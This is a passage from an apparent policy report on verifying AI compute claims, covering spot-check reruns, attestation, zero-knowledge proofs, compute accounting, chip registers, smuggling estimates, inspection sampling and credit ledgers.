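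The company's help page *What is Proof-of-Work?* describes an hourly test in which each device has to find a number that produces a particular pattern, such as a hash that starts with a certain number of zeros. The only known way to find one is trial and error, but checking it takes a moment. If the hash had to start with 40 zero bits, a device would need about a trillion attempts on average. The test also checks the device's memory, so that a cheap card can't pass for an expensive one that solves puzzles equally fast.

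The test can occupy a device for up to 15 minutes an hour. It shows that a real machine of roughly the right speed was present, but the supplier could pass the test and then send customers made-up results.

### Repeating random segments

An auditor can check a long job by repeating small parts of it. During a training run, the operator saves the model's state at regular intervals. At the end, it gives the auditor a hash of every saved state, which commits the operator to those states. The auditor then chooses some segments at random, asks for the state at the start of each, reruns them, and checks that each resulting state matches the hash the operator gave. The auditor chooses the segments only after receiving the hashes, because an operator that knew the choice in advance could compute only those segments.

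If the operator faked a share *f* of the segments, *n* random checks catch at least one fake with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 10% of the segments are faked, 30 random checks will find at least one fake with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96%. If 1% are faked, that probability falls to 26%, and the auditor needs about 300 checks to reach 95%.

The total number of segments hardly affects these odds, but using more segments reduces the share of the run that must be checked. Thirty segments are 3% of a run divided into 1,000, and 0.3% of one divided into 10,000. But shorter segments need more storage, because there are more states to save. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored with the usual training records as 32-bit numbers, takes up 96 gigabytes, so 1,000 saved states would fill 96 terabytes.

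A deposit deters cheating in the same way as the collateral in the earlier scheme for buying inference from strangers, and its size depends on how much of the job an operator might fake. Suppose a job costs the operator *W* to perform and the customer pays *P* afterwards. The auditor inspects a share *q* of all jobs, and an operator that fails an inspection loses both the payment and a deposit *D*. Faking a share *f* of the segments saves *fW*, so cheating doesn't pay if

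*q*[1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>](*P* + *D*) > *fW*,

which means that the deposit has to satisfy

*D* > *fW* / (*q*[1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>]) − *P*.

Suppose a job costs $1,000 to perform and sells for $1,200. If the auditor makes 30 checks on every job, the operator doesn't need to leave a deposit, because the risk of losing the payment is enough to deter faking. If the auditor makes those checks on only one job in 20, a deposit of about $890 deters an operator from faking 10% of the segments. But an operator that fakes the whole job saves $1,000 and has a 95% chance of escaping inspection, so deterring it takes a deposit of $18,800, nearly 16 times the job's price.

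With a deposit that large, if one check in 1,000 wrongly failed, an honest operator would lose on average about $30 of its $200 profit per job. One false alarm could bankrupt a small operator.

Earlier schemes tried to rerun less of the computation. In proof-of-learning (2021), the auditor reran the segments of training in which the model's parameters had changed most, on the assumption that honest training usually changes them only a little. Proof-of-training-data tested whether each saved model had memorised the data it was supposed to have just been trained on. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes both as narrow heuristics without rigorous guarantees.

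### Why honest GPUs disagree

A hash comparison fails if even one bit differs, and two GPUs that run the same job correctly can give slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, if a machine that keeps four significant digits adds 4 to 10,000, it gets 10,004 and rounds to 10,000. Adding another 4 again gives 10,000. But if it first adds the two 4s and then adds 8 to 10,000, it gets 10,008, which it rounds to 10,010.

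GPUs split long sums among thousands of circuits, and different GPU models split them differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which the same operation produces 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. Over a long training run, such differences can add up to a noticeably different trained model.

The simplest response is to accept results that agree within a tolerance, which BOINC allows. A tolerance works badly for simulations in which tiny errors grow, so BOINC can also send all copies of a job to computers of the same type. With AI, an operator could also run a cheaper, less precise version of the model and still stay within the tolerance.

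An auditor who knows enough about the original conditions can eliminate much of the apparent randomness when repeating a computation. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, repeated language-model inference with the same type of chip, software, number format and division of work among chips. The results matched to the last bit, except in a few programs that added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

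Most of these conditions stay fixed while a service is running. The main one that changes is the batch size, which affects how the software divides up the sums. The operator would have to record this one extra whole number for each pass through the model. The auditor doesn't need the same chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs, and used it to run a complete pass through a model with 4 billion parameters.

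Rounding errors can help show which hardware did the work. If an operator charges for an H100 but uses an A100, the last digits of the results may reveal the substitution. The method might not distinguish an H100 from an H200, because both do their arithmetic on the same logic die design.

Other researchers change the computation so that it always gives the same result. An early set of programs that kept the order of addition the same for every batch size reduced throughput by about 20%, according to Cankaya, though the Chinese company DeepSeek has since reported minimal overhead for its own programs. *LLM-42* (2026) instead lets the server generate text at full speed, then checks the tokens and redoes any that don't match. *DiFR* (2025) develops ways to verify inference despite the differences that remain when operators use different chips and software.

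### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

A customer who can't rerun even a segment can hire two operators to do the same job. If their answers differ, the customer needs to find out which is wrong without repeating the work. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposed a "verification game" for this in a system called TrueBit. The two sides compare their records of the computation, find the part where they first disagree, and repeat the comparison within that part until the dispute concerns a step so small that a judge with very little computing power can perform it.

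Verde, from the company Gensyn, adapts the game to AI. Suppose two operators each train a model for 8,000 steps and end up with different parameters. Each has saved its state every 400 steps and sends the referee hashes of the 20 saved states. The hashes show which stretch of 400 steps contains the first disagreement. The operators rerun that stretch, saving their states every 20 steps, and then rerun the 20 steps in which they first differ, saving after every step. The referee then knows which step is in dispute, and each operator has repeated a little over 5% of the run.

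A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, each with its own inputs and outputs. The operators also send hashes of these inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation on which the operators disagree. If they give the same inputs but different outputs, the referee performs that operation to see who is wrong. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

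The referee has little work to do, but the two operators together do at least twice the work of one, and both have to add numbers in the same order. RepOps, Gensyn's software for enforcing that order, made a 1-billion-parameter model take 58% longer to run and 67% longer to train on an A100. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer, so two operators would use about 4.5 times as much GPU time as one doing the job normally. These tests used 32-bit numbers and a single GPU at each site, whereas large training runs use shorter numbers and thousands of GPUs.

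One way to check a computation is to have two operators run it and to resolve any dispute between their answers. This proves which answer is right if at least one operator is honest. If both give the same false answer, perhaps because they have the same owner, there is no dispute and the error goes undetected. *EigenAI* (2026) uses bit-exact inference so that independent operators can check one another's answers simply by comparing them.

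TrueBit's design also addresses the risk that nobody would bother to check. Paying people to check rewards those who approve everything without looking. Paying them only for finding errors doesn't help if cheating is rare, because they expect to find nothing. TrueBit therefore makes operators occasionally submit wrong answers on purpose, and pays a large prize to whoever notices. If a check costs $10 and one answer in 1,000 contains a deliberate error, the prize has to exceed $10,000 to make checking worthwhile.

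### Attestation from protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. Before sending any data, the customer checks that the software hash in the processor's attestation matches the program they expect. If the program also uses a GPU, the customer checks the GPU's attestation too.

Confidential computing now reduces performance only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same jobs on eight B200s with and without protection. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, while poorly configured inference lost 30 to 40%. Training on all eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%, because the chips encrypt everything they send one another. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured losses of 4 to 8% on the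 older H100. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure, but researchers have published attacks on some kinds of protected hardware, as they have on proof-of-learning.

An attestation proves which software started but not how much work it did, so the software also needs its own meter. *VERICOUNT* (Tople, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes a meter for cloud billing, designed because providers and customers both have reasons to lie about usage. The meter measures time with the processor's protected clock. *AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) points out that the operator can't change the clock's reading but can delay its delivery, which makes the program seem to have run for longer.

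AccTEE counts instructions instead. The customer translates the program into WebAssembly, a format that runs on many kinds of machine. A protected tool then adds a counter to the program and signs the result. A second protected tool, on the operator's machine, checks the signature, runs the job and produces a usage log. Customer and operator can both inspect the code of both tools beforehand, and attestation confirms that the inspected versions are the ones running. The same job with the same input gives the same count on every machine, so the bill is no larger when the job runs on a slow computer.

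Counting added at most 10% to the running time in realistic uses. Running the program in the protected area added much more, making it take 2.1 times as long as normal on average, partly because the Intel processors of the time had only 93 megabytes of usable protected memory.

AccTEE measures work on a CPU, and a GPU version would need a different counter. Nvidia's protected mode disables detailed profiling and restricts precise timers because they could leak information about the customer's data, so the attested software could instead calculate the FLOP from the size of each matrix multiplication it sends to the GPU.

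### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without requiring trust in a chip maker or a second operator. The prover writes the computation as equations between whole numbers, then commits to every intermediate value, much as an operator commits to its logs with a hash. Random challenges combine billions of equations into a few that the verifier can check. If any original equation is false, the combined ones almost certainly fail too. Sumcheck, a common technique, checks a claim about a sum of a billion terms in only 30 short rounds. "Zero-knowledge" means the proof also hides the private data, such as the model's parameters.

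Proofs of inference have become much faster to produce. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the inference for a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Per parameter and token, that is at least 40 times as fast as zkLLM, a 2024 system, though Sable used a newer GPU. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and an ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Sable doesn't hide the model's parameters, so it suits models that anyone can download.

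The proof also covers a slightly different model. Because the proof needs exact arithmetic, Sable replaces the usual rounded fractions with whole numbers. The converted model chose the same next token as the original in 86% of cases on a standard text. A customer who wants the original model's exact behaviour would not get it, even with a valid proof.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's parameters and works on a 400-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 4. *Maverick* (2026) reports that proving one token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds on an H100, and checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. Proving requests in batches of 24 is faster, at about 111 tokens per second by Solberg's account, or about 9 seconds per 1,024-token request.

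A customer who checks each answer as it arrives can avoid most of this cost. Suppose the server has to multiply a matrix *W* by a list of numbers *x* and returns the answer *y*. The customer has secretly chosen a random list *r* and calculated *rW* in advance. They then check whether

*r* · *y* = (*rW*) · *x*.

For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 20,000 multiplications instead of 100 million, and a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass. *Maverick* has the customer store similar projections of the model's parameters. For Llama 4, the customer stores 3.3 gigabytes of projections instead of about 400 gigabytes of parameters, and the server does no extra work. But a customer who knows *r* could forge an answer that passes, so the check can't convince an outside auditor.

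Another compromise is to prove only random parts of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along random paths through the model. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. As with random segments, a single check may miss a small deviation.

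Training still takes far more computation to prove. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to the earlier 30-day run on 6,000 H100s, the same chips would need about 82 years to prove it.

Suppose the cancer laboratory's 310 GPU-hours went on fine-tuning a language model on eight GPUs. The measured overheads give a rough idea of what each method would add:

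| Method | Extra GPU-hours | What the laboratory has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning 30 of 1,000 segments | 9 | The auditor, and the odds |
| Two operators using RepOps | 1,090 | At least one of the operators |
| Attestation | 30 to 45 | The chip makers and the attested software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 310,000 | The cryptography |

The figures come from different models and chips, and RepOps doesn't yet support jobs that use several GPUs.

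### Correct results and computation spent

A correct result doesn't show how much computation went into it. If 1,000 customers ask a model the same question, an operator that always picks the most likely next token can compute the answer once and send out 1,000 copies. Each copy would match the result of a rerun and could come with a valid proof. An operator can also skip every multiplication by zero without changing the result. If half the numbers in a matrix are zero, it could charge for twice as many multiplications as it performed.

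The gap is widest for training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a trained model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. For models with just over a billion parameters, generating the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds, however long the training took. The proof is useful to a customer who ordered a good model, but it doesn't show how much computation the training used. A company that claimed credits for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training could have downloaded somebody else's model and improved it slightly using a millionth of the computation. Rerunning random segments of the training is better evidence, because the company would have to produce a series of saved states, each leading to the next.

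If credits are based on the computation actually spent, an operator that chooses its own program can earn more credits by choosing a wasteful one. AccTEE would count every unnecessary instruction. The issuer can avoid this by setting a fixed number of credits for each type of job, as BOINC does for projects whose jobs all do the same computation. An operator that finds a faster method then keeps the savings, and the customer still gets the result they paid for.

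A fixed charge doesn't work when the laboratory runs its own program and nobody knows in advance how long it will take. The operator is then selling machine time, and an attested meter is the best evidence that the time was delivered. io.net's puzzles come closer to proving that a machine performed a given amount of computation, because nobody knows a shortcut for solving them, but a data centre running only these puzzles would produce nothing a customer could use.

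## Finding computation that was not reported

An auditor who checks only declared jobs will not find work that a company left out of its accounts. To look for it, the auditor has to start with all the computation the company's chips could have done and subtract whatever the company can explain.

### A balance for each site

For each data centre, the auditor can draw up a monthly balance in GPU-hours:

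capacity = hours covered by retired credits + verified idle time + repairs + unexplained remainder.

The company with 10,000 H100s can supply 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose it retires credits for its declared run on 6,000 chips and can document how it used most of the remaining capacity.

| Entry | GPU-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Retired credits | 4,320,000 | 60% |
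| Verified idle time | 2,664,000 | 37% |
| Repairs | 72,000 | 1% |
| Unexplained remainder | 144,000 | 2% |

The remainder is equivalent to 200 chips running all month. Lost paperwork or hidden work could explain it. At 40% utilisation, 200 chips would perform about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 2% of what the company's permits allow.

The RAND report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this comparison of total with declared use "compute accounting". If credits are in FLOP, the auditor also has to work out how many chip-hours the declared operations should have taken. One option in the report is to assume high utilisation, so that a company can't gain spare hours by working more efficiently than the auditor expected.

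That assumption can make an honest company look guilty. If the auditor assumed 50%, the declared run should have taken only 3.46 million GPU-hours. The auditor would add the other 864,000 GPU-hours to the remainder, making it seven times as large. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such companies become more efficient. Alternatively, the auditor could check whether each chip's power use and data traffic fit the declared job.

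Idle time is easiest to verify when the chips are switched off. An inspector could seal the racks and look for broken seals on the next visit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to detect undeclared movement or use of nuclear material.

A false balance can leave out four things:

| What the company leaves out | Effect on the balance | Evidence that could expose it |
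|---|---|---|
| Chips | Capacity is too low | Chip register, sales records, searches for unknown sites |
| Hours | Idle time or repairs are too high | Inspections, independent meters |
| Operations | The hours add up, but the company retires too few FLOP credits | Reruns of declared jobs, measured utilisation |
| The kind of work | The company retires credits at too low a rate | Classification of jobs |

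*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a further check for sites the auditor already knows about. A recorder hashes and timestamps all data entering and leaving the data centre. The company must later show, on request, that its declared jobs explain that traffic. The method doesn't address chips at undeclared sites.

### How nuclear inspectors treat missing material

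The IAEA has used similar balances for decades to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. For a plant that handles plutonium, the balance is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The result is rarely exactly zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. Inspectors therefore compare it with its standard error, *σ*, which they calculate from the accuracy of the measurements. If they investigate whenever the missing amount exceeds 1.645*σ*, they will raise a false alarm in 5% of periods when nothing was diverted, and have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion of 3.3*σ*.

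Losses are harder to detect at large plants because the measurement error grows with the amount of material, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year separates roughly 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. With a measurement error of 1%, *σ* is 80 kilograms, and the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is about 260 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over 25 years. Officials later recalculated the losses and cut the discrepancy to 59 kilograms, still enough for several bombs.

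Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in that inspectors can count them one by one, but hours of use depend on measurements and assumptions. Suppose the error in the company's balance is 1% of capacity, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The alarm would go off at about 118,000, so the remainder of 144,000 would trigger an investigation. But if the company really had hidden 144,000 GPU-hours, the alarm would go off only 64% of the time, because measurement errors could make the remainder look smaller. The smallest amount the auditor could reliably detect is about 237,000 GPU-hours, or 330 chips running all month.

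For an operator with a million chips, the same 1% error would raise that figure to 33,000 chips, enough for three 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training runs a month. Nuclear inspectors divide large plants into areas with separate balances, and an auditor could do the same with the halls of a data centre.

Adding up several months also makes hidden computation easier to detect. If the company hid the work of 100 chips every month, a balance for a single month would reveal it 26% of the time, and a balance for the whole year 97% of the time. These figures assume that each month's error is independent. An auditor who misjudged utilisation in the same direction every month would gain nothing from the longer period.

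### Keeping track of the chips

The capacity figure in the balance is only as accurate as the list of chips it is calculated from. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a treaty under which countries would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip in their territory, as well as the machines that make them. Countries could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, except for a limited time in transit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would have owners update the register of chips at every sale.

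New chips are fairly easy to register because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. For existing chips, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census based on chip makers' records and predicts very high coverage, because a few multinational companies own most of the chips. Perfect coverage would be much harder, partly because governments could press companies to falsify their records.

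The auditor has to check that each registered chip is still at its recorded location. One way is to send the chip a message that only it can answer and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip has moved, because the network may be slow.

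In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that checking chips' locations by timing their replies to servers would cost under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. The method doesn't cover chips in shipment or storage, and a determined owner can falsify the timing. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that such systems only report whether a chip is in the permitted region, so somebody else has to act on the report. The Chip Security Act, the US bill that would require location checks for exported chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

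Inspectors can also ask for the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that US officials choose serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby embassy or consulate. This would add little work for a data centre, which already replaces about nine in every 2,000 chips each year because of faults. The officials could lend the owner a spare while the chip is away.

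Visits to data centres provide stronger evidence but cost more. Inspectors compare serial numbers with the register and should also test that the machines work. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas to stand in for servers that had already left.

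Even careful inspections of declared sites can miss computation done elsewhere. In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on the facilities that countries had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It now considers everything it knows about a country's nuclear capabilities. A compute auditor could likewise use chip sales, electricity records and satellite images to look for undeclared sites.

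Satellite searches work best for large data centres, whose cooling equipment stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest detectable size at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the study they rely on, software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They warn that if an owner tries to hide a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection.

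### How many chips are missing

Koopmanschap and Barten start with Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, though that figure is their judgement rather than a count. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI had located data centres holding just 15% of the total, though it had looked only for large ones.

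Some of the untraced chips were probably smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that authorities and journalists had noticed about a quarter of the smuggling, and got 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling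 between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that bypassed these sellers, Epoch AI got 700,000.

The weakest assumption is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true share were 80% instead of 25%, the first estimate would fall by more than two thirds. The second estimate takes its method and many of its numbers from an earlier study by the think tank CNAS. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

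Trade records provide separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, although the two customs services may also have classified some goods differently.

Sales figures are useful for finding large gaps in reported computation, but not for auditing a single site. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from its revenue and prices. Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. At an average price of $25,000, that would be about 4.1 million chips. A 10% lower average price would raise the estimate by about 450,000.

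A Chinese regulator might know exactly where a smuggled chip is. But if all 660,000 H100-equivalents were outside a worldwide permit scheme, they could complete about 66 training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each in a month at 40% utilisation. A 2% remainder at one declared site is a small problem by comparison.

### Checking a random sample

At a declared site, an inspector can check a random sample of chips, much as an auditor reruns random segments of a training run. Suppose 200 of the company's 10,000 chips hold unreported work, and an inspector can recognise it in a chip's records. If the inspector checks 150 chips at random, the probability of finding at least one of the 200 is

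1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup> ≈ 95%.

If 200 of 10,000 chips held hidden work, an inspector who checked 150 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 200, assuming each check always recognised hidden work. That chance would fall to 91% if each check recognised hidden work only 80% of the time, or to 53% if recognition were perfect but only 50 chips held hidden work. If the 200 chips were among 100,000, the inspector would need about 1,500 checks for the same 95% chance. If one check in 100 wrongly flagged a chip with no hidden work, 150 checks would produce about 1.5 false alarms on average, and the inspector would have to investigate each of them.

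In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) worked out how to use such samples to find large training runs. ("Chinchilla" is a language model.) At random moments, firmware on each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and record the copy's hash. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the company would have to produce records of a training run that led to exactly that copy.

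To catch a run with probability *p*, inspectors need to check *s* chips in every monitoring period of *m* days, where

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)] × *m*/*T*

and

*q* = [*H*/(*aTC*)] × (1 − e<sup>−*fm*</sup>).

Here *H* is the size of the run in FLOP, *T* its length in days, *a* the number of FLOP a chip can do in a day, *C* the number of chips the company owns and *f* the average number of copies each chip saves per day. The run needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, and dividing that number by *C* gives their share of the company's chips. The last bracket is the chance that a chip saved at least one copy during the period. So *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run.

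Shavit assumed that each chip saves a copy every ten days on average and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. For the company with 10,000 H100s, a year-long run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would need at least 314 chips. Inspectors would have to check about 76 chips a year, or six a month. Shavit's own results cover smaller and larger owners:

| Size of run | Checks a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
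|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | – | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easier to catch because they leave traces on more chips. The guarantee applies only to runs that reach at least twice the size of *H*, since a copy saved before the run passes the legal limit isn't evidence of a violation.

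Shavit also estimated the staff needed to find a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP anywhere in the world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to make 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The world's computing capacity has since reached the level in this scenario. If the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 grow 2.6-fold each year, the scheme will need about 300 inspectors in January 2027 and nearly 800 a year later.

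### What later studies added

Shavit's scheme depends on a complete register and on firmware that the owner can't secretly replace. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to protect the firmware. They would add devices outside the chips, such as power sensors and taps on the cables between chips. They would also rely on people, through whistleblower protection, staff interviews and national intelligence. Any of these six "layers", including the chips' own security, could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so a government wouldn't have to trust a single technology. Companies and governments could start using the methods that rely on people fairly soon, but it is unclear how well those methods would work against a small, loyal group.

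Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the RAND report, one from Oxford and two from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Seven include inspectors at data centres, six include satellite images and five include protection for whistleblowers. Overall, the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the legal limit falls.

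MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let countries keep using AI chips as long as inspectors could verify what the chips were doing. Monitoring would start at 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Satellites can reliably find a data centre only if it is about 600 times that size, so the treaty would depend on sales records and informants to find data centres between those sizes.

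### When a small remainder matters

The 200 chips in the company's remainder would take about four years to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation. A regulator who cares only about runs of that size could tolerate the remainder this year. But after two years of the sixfold annual progress described earlier, the same 200 chips could match that run in about six weeks. The regulator would have to keep lowering the tolerance to maintain the same protection.

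A cap on total use is more sensitive to small amounts of unreported computation because they add up even without coordination. If every site in the world hid 2% of its capacity, the total would be 300,000 of the 15 million H100-equivalents. Even scattered over thousands of sites, these chips could serve customers or run experiments, and their owners would need to buy fewer permits. A regulator could respond by counting the remainder as use. The company in the example would then retire credits for another 144,000 GPU-hours and would have reason to keep better records. An honest company with poor meters would also have to retire more credits, so this works best if the regulator counts only the part of the remainder that exceeds normal measurement error.

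### Audits and fines

Like the deposits described earlier, a fine deters a company if

probability of detection × fine > gain from cheating.

Suppose a permit for 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP costs $100, as in the earlier example. The company saves about $205,000 by hiding the work of 200 chips for a month. If an inspector checks 150 chips every month, the chance of detection is 95%, and a fine of $216,000 is enough. If the inspector checks only one random month a year, the chance of catching a single month of cheating falls to about 8%, and the fine has to exceed $2.6 million.

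Keeping longer records is cheaper than making more visits. If the chips kept tamper-evident logs for a year, one annual audit could cover the whole year, and the smaller fine would again be enough. The audit might still come too late if the cap is meant to stop a dangerous model from being trained, since a fine doesn't undo the training.

Much of the evidence will be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely and, if necessary, demand more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, inspectors could ask the owner to switch the chips off during the investigation. Partial penalties could deter a company from committing many small violations that inspectors could not prove.

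Between countries, the main penalty for cheating is the other side's response when it finds out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country. Secretly resuming development is worth 3.2 if the other country doesn't notice in time, and 1.0 if it does and resumes too. Undetected cheating therefore gains 0.7, and detection lowers the payoff by 2.2. A detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, removes the expected gain from cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. Gan chose these values for illustration, and deterring a government that cared more about winning would require a higher probability of detection.

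Inspectors also have to detect a violation early enough for the other country to respond. In the model, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause. Because computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, it needs only 8.6 months if it starts cheating a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

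The less time the country behind needs to catch up, the more inspections the countries need, and in Gan's example the cost outweighs the benefit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections would extend this to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement not worth starting. If the country behind had as much computing capacity as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The growth of computing capacity matters as much as the cost of inspections. If capacity doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. A limit on chip production, like the one in Plan A, would therefore also give inspectors more time.

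## The ledger: recording, transferring and retiring credits

An auditor who compares a company's retired credits with the capacity of its chips relies on the ledger that recorded those retirements. The ledger has to prevent anyone from spending a credit twice or creating credits outside the issuer's rules, and it has to link every retirement to a meter reading. Its keeper also needs a way to correct errors, and operators need a way to keep working when the network fails.

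### One job in the books

In double-entry bookkeeping, every entry takes an amount from one account and adds the same amount to another. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 credits and places a hold on 600 of them for a job. The job uses 540, and the laboratory later sells 100 credits to another group.

| Step | Issuer | Laboratory, available | Laboratory, on hold | Retired | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
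| Issue 1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold 600 | −1,000 | 400 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Retire 540 | −1,000 | 400 | 60 | 540 | 0 |
| Release 60 | −1,000 | 460 | 0 | 540 | 0 |
| Sell 100 | −1,000 | 360 | 0 | 540 | 100 |

Each row adds up to zero because the issuer's account shows every credit it has created as a negative number. If the keeper gave a friend 50 credits without subtracting them from the issuer's account, the row would add up to 50, and anyone who could see all the balances would notice.

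The ledger has to check the balance and place the hold in a single step. Otherwise, if two operators each requested 600 credits from a balance of 1,000 at the same moment, the ledger could check the balance for both requests before recording either hold, and approve 1,200 credits. The retirement entry should contain the job's number and a hash of the signed meter reading, so that nobody can later swap the reading or use it for a second job.

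If a network failure cuts two data centres off from the ledger and each has a record of the same 1,000-credit balance, they can either refuse all new jobs or risk overspending by accepting 600 credits' worth each. Dividing the balance beforehand avoids this problem. With 500 credits assigned to each site, both can keep working without overspending, though a job at one site can't use credits assigned to the other. ACCESS already divides balances between machines in this way.

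### Banks for grid computing

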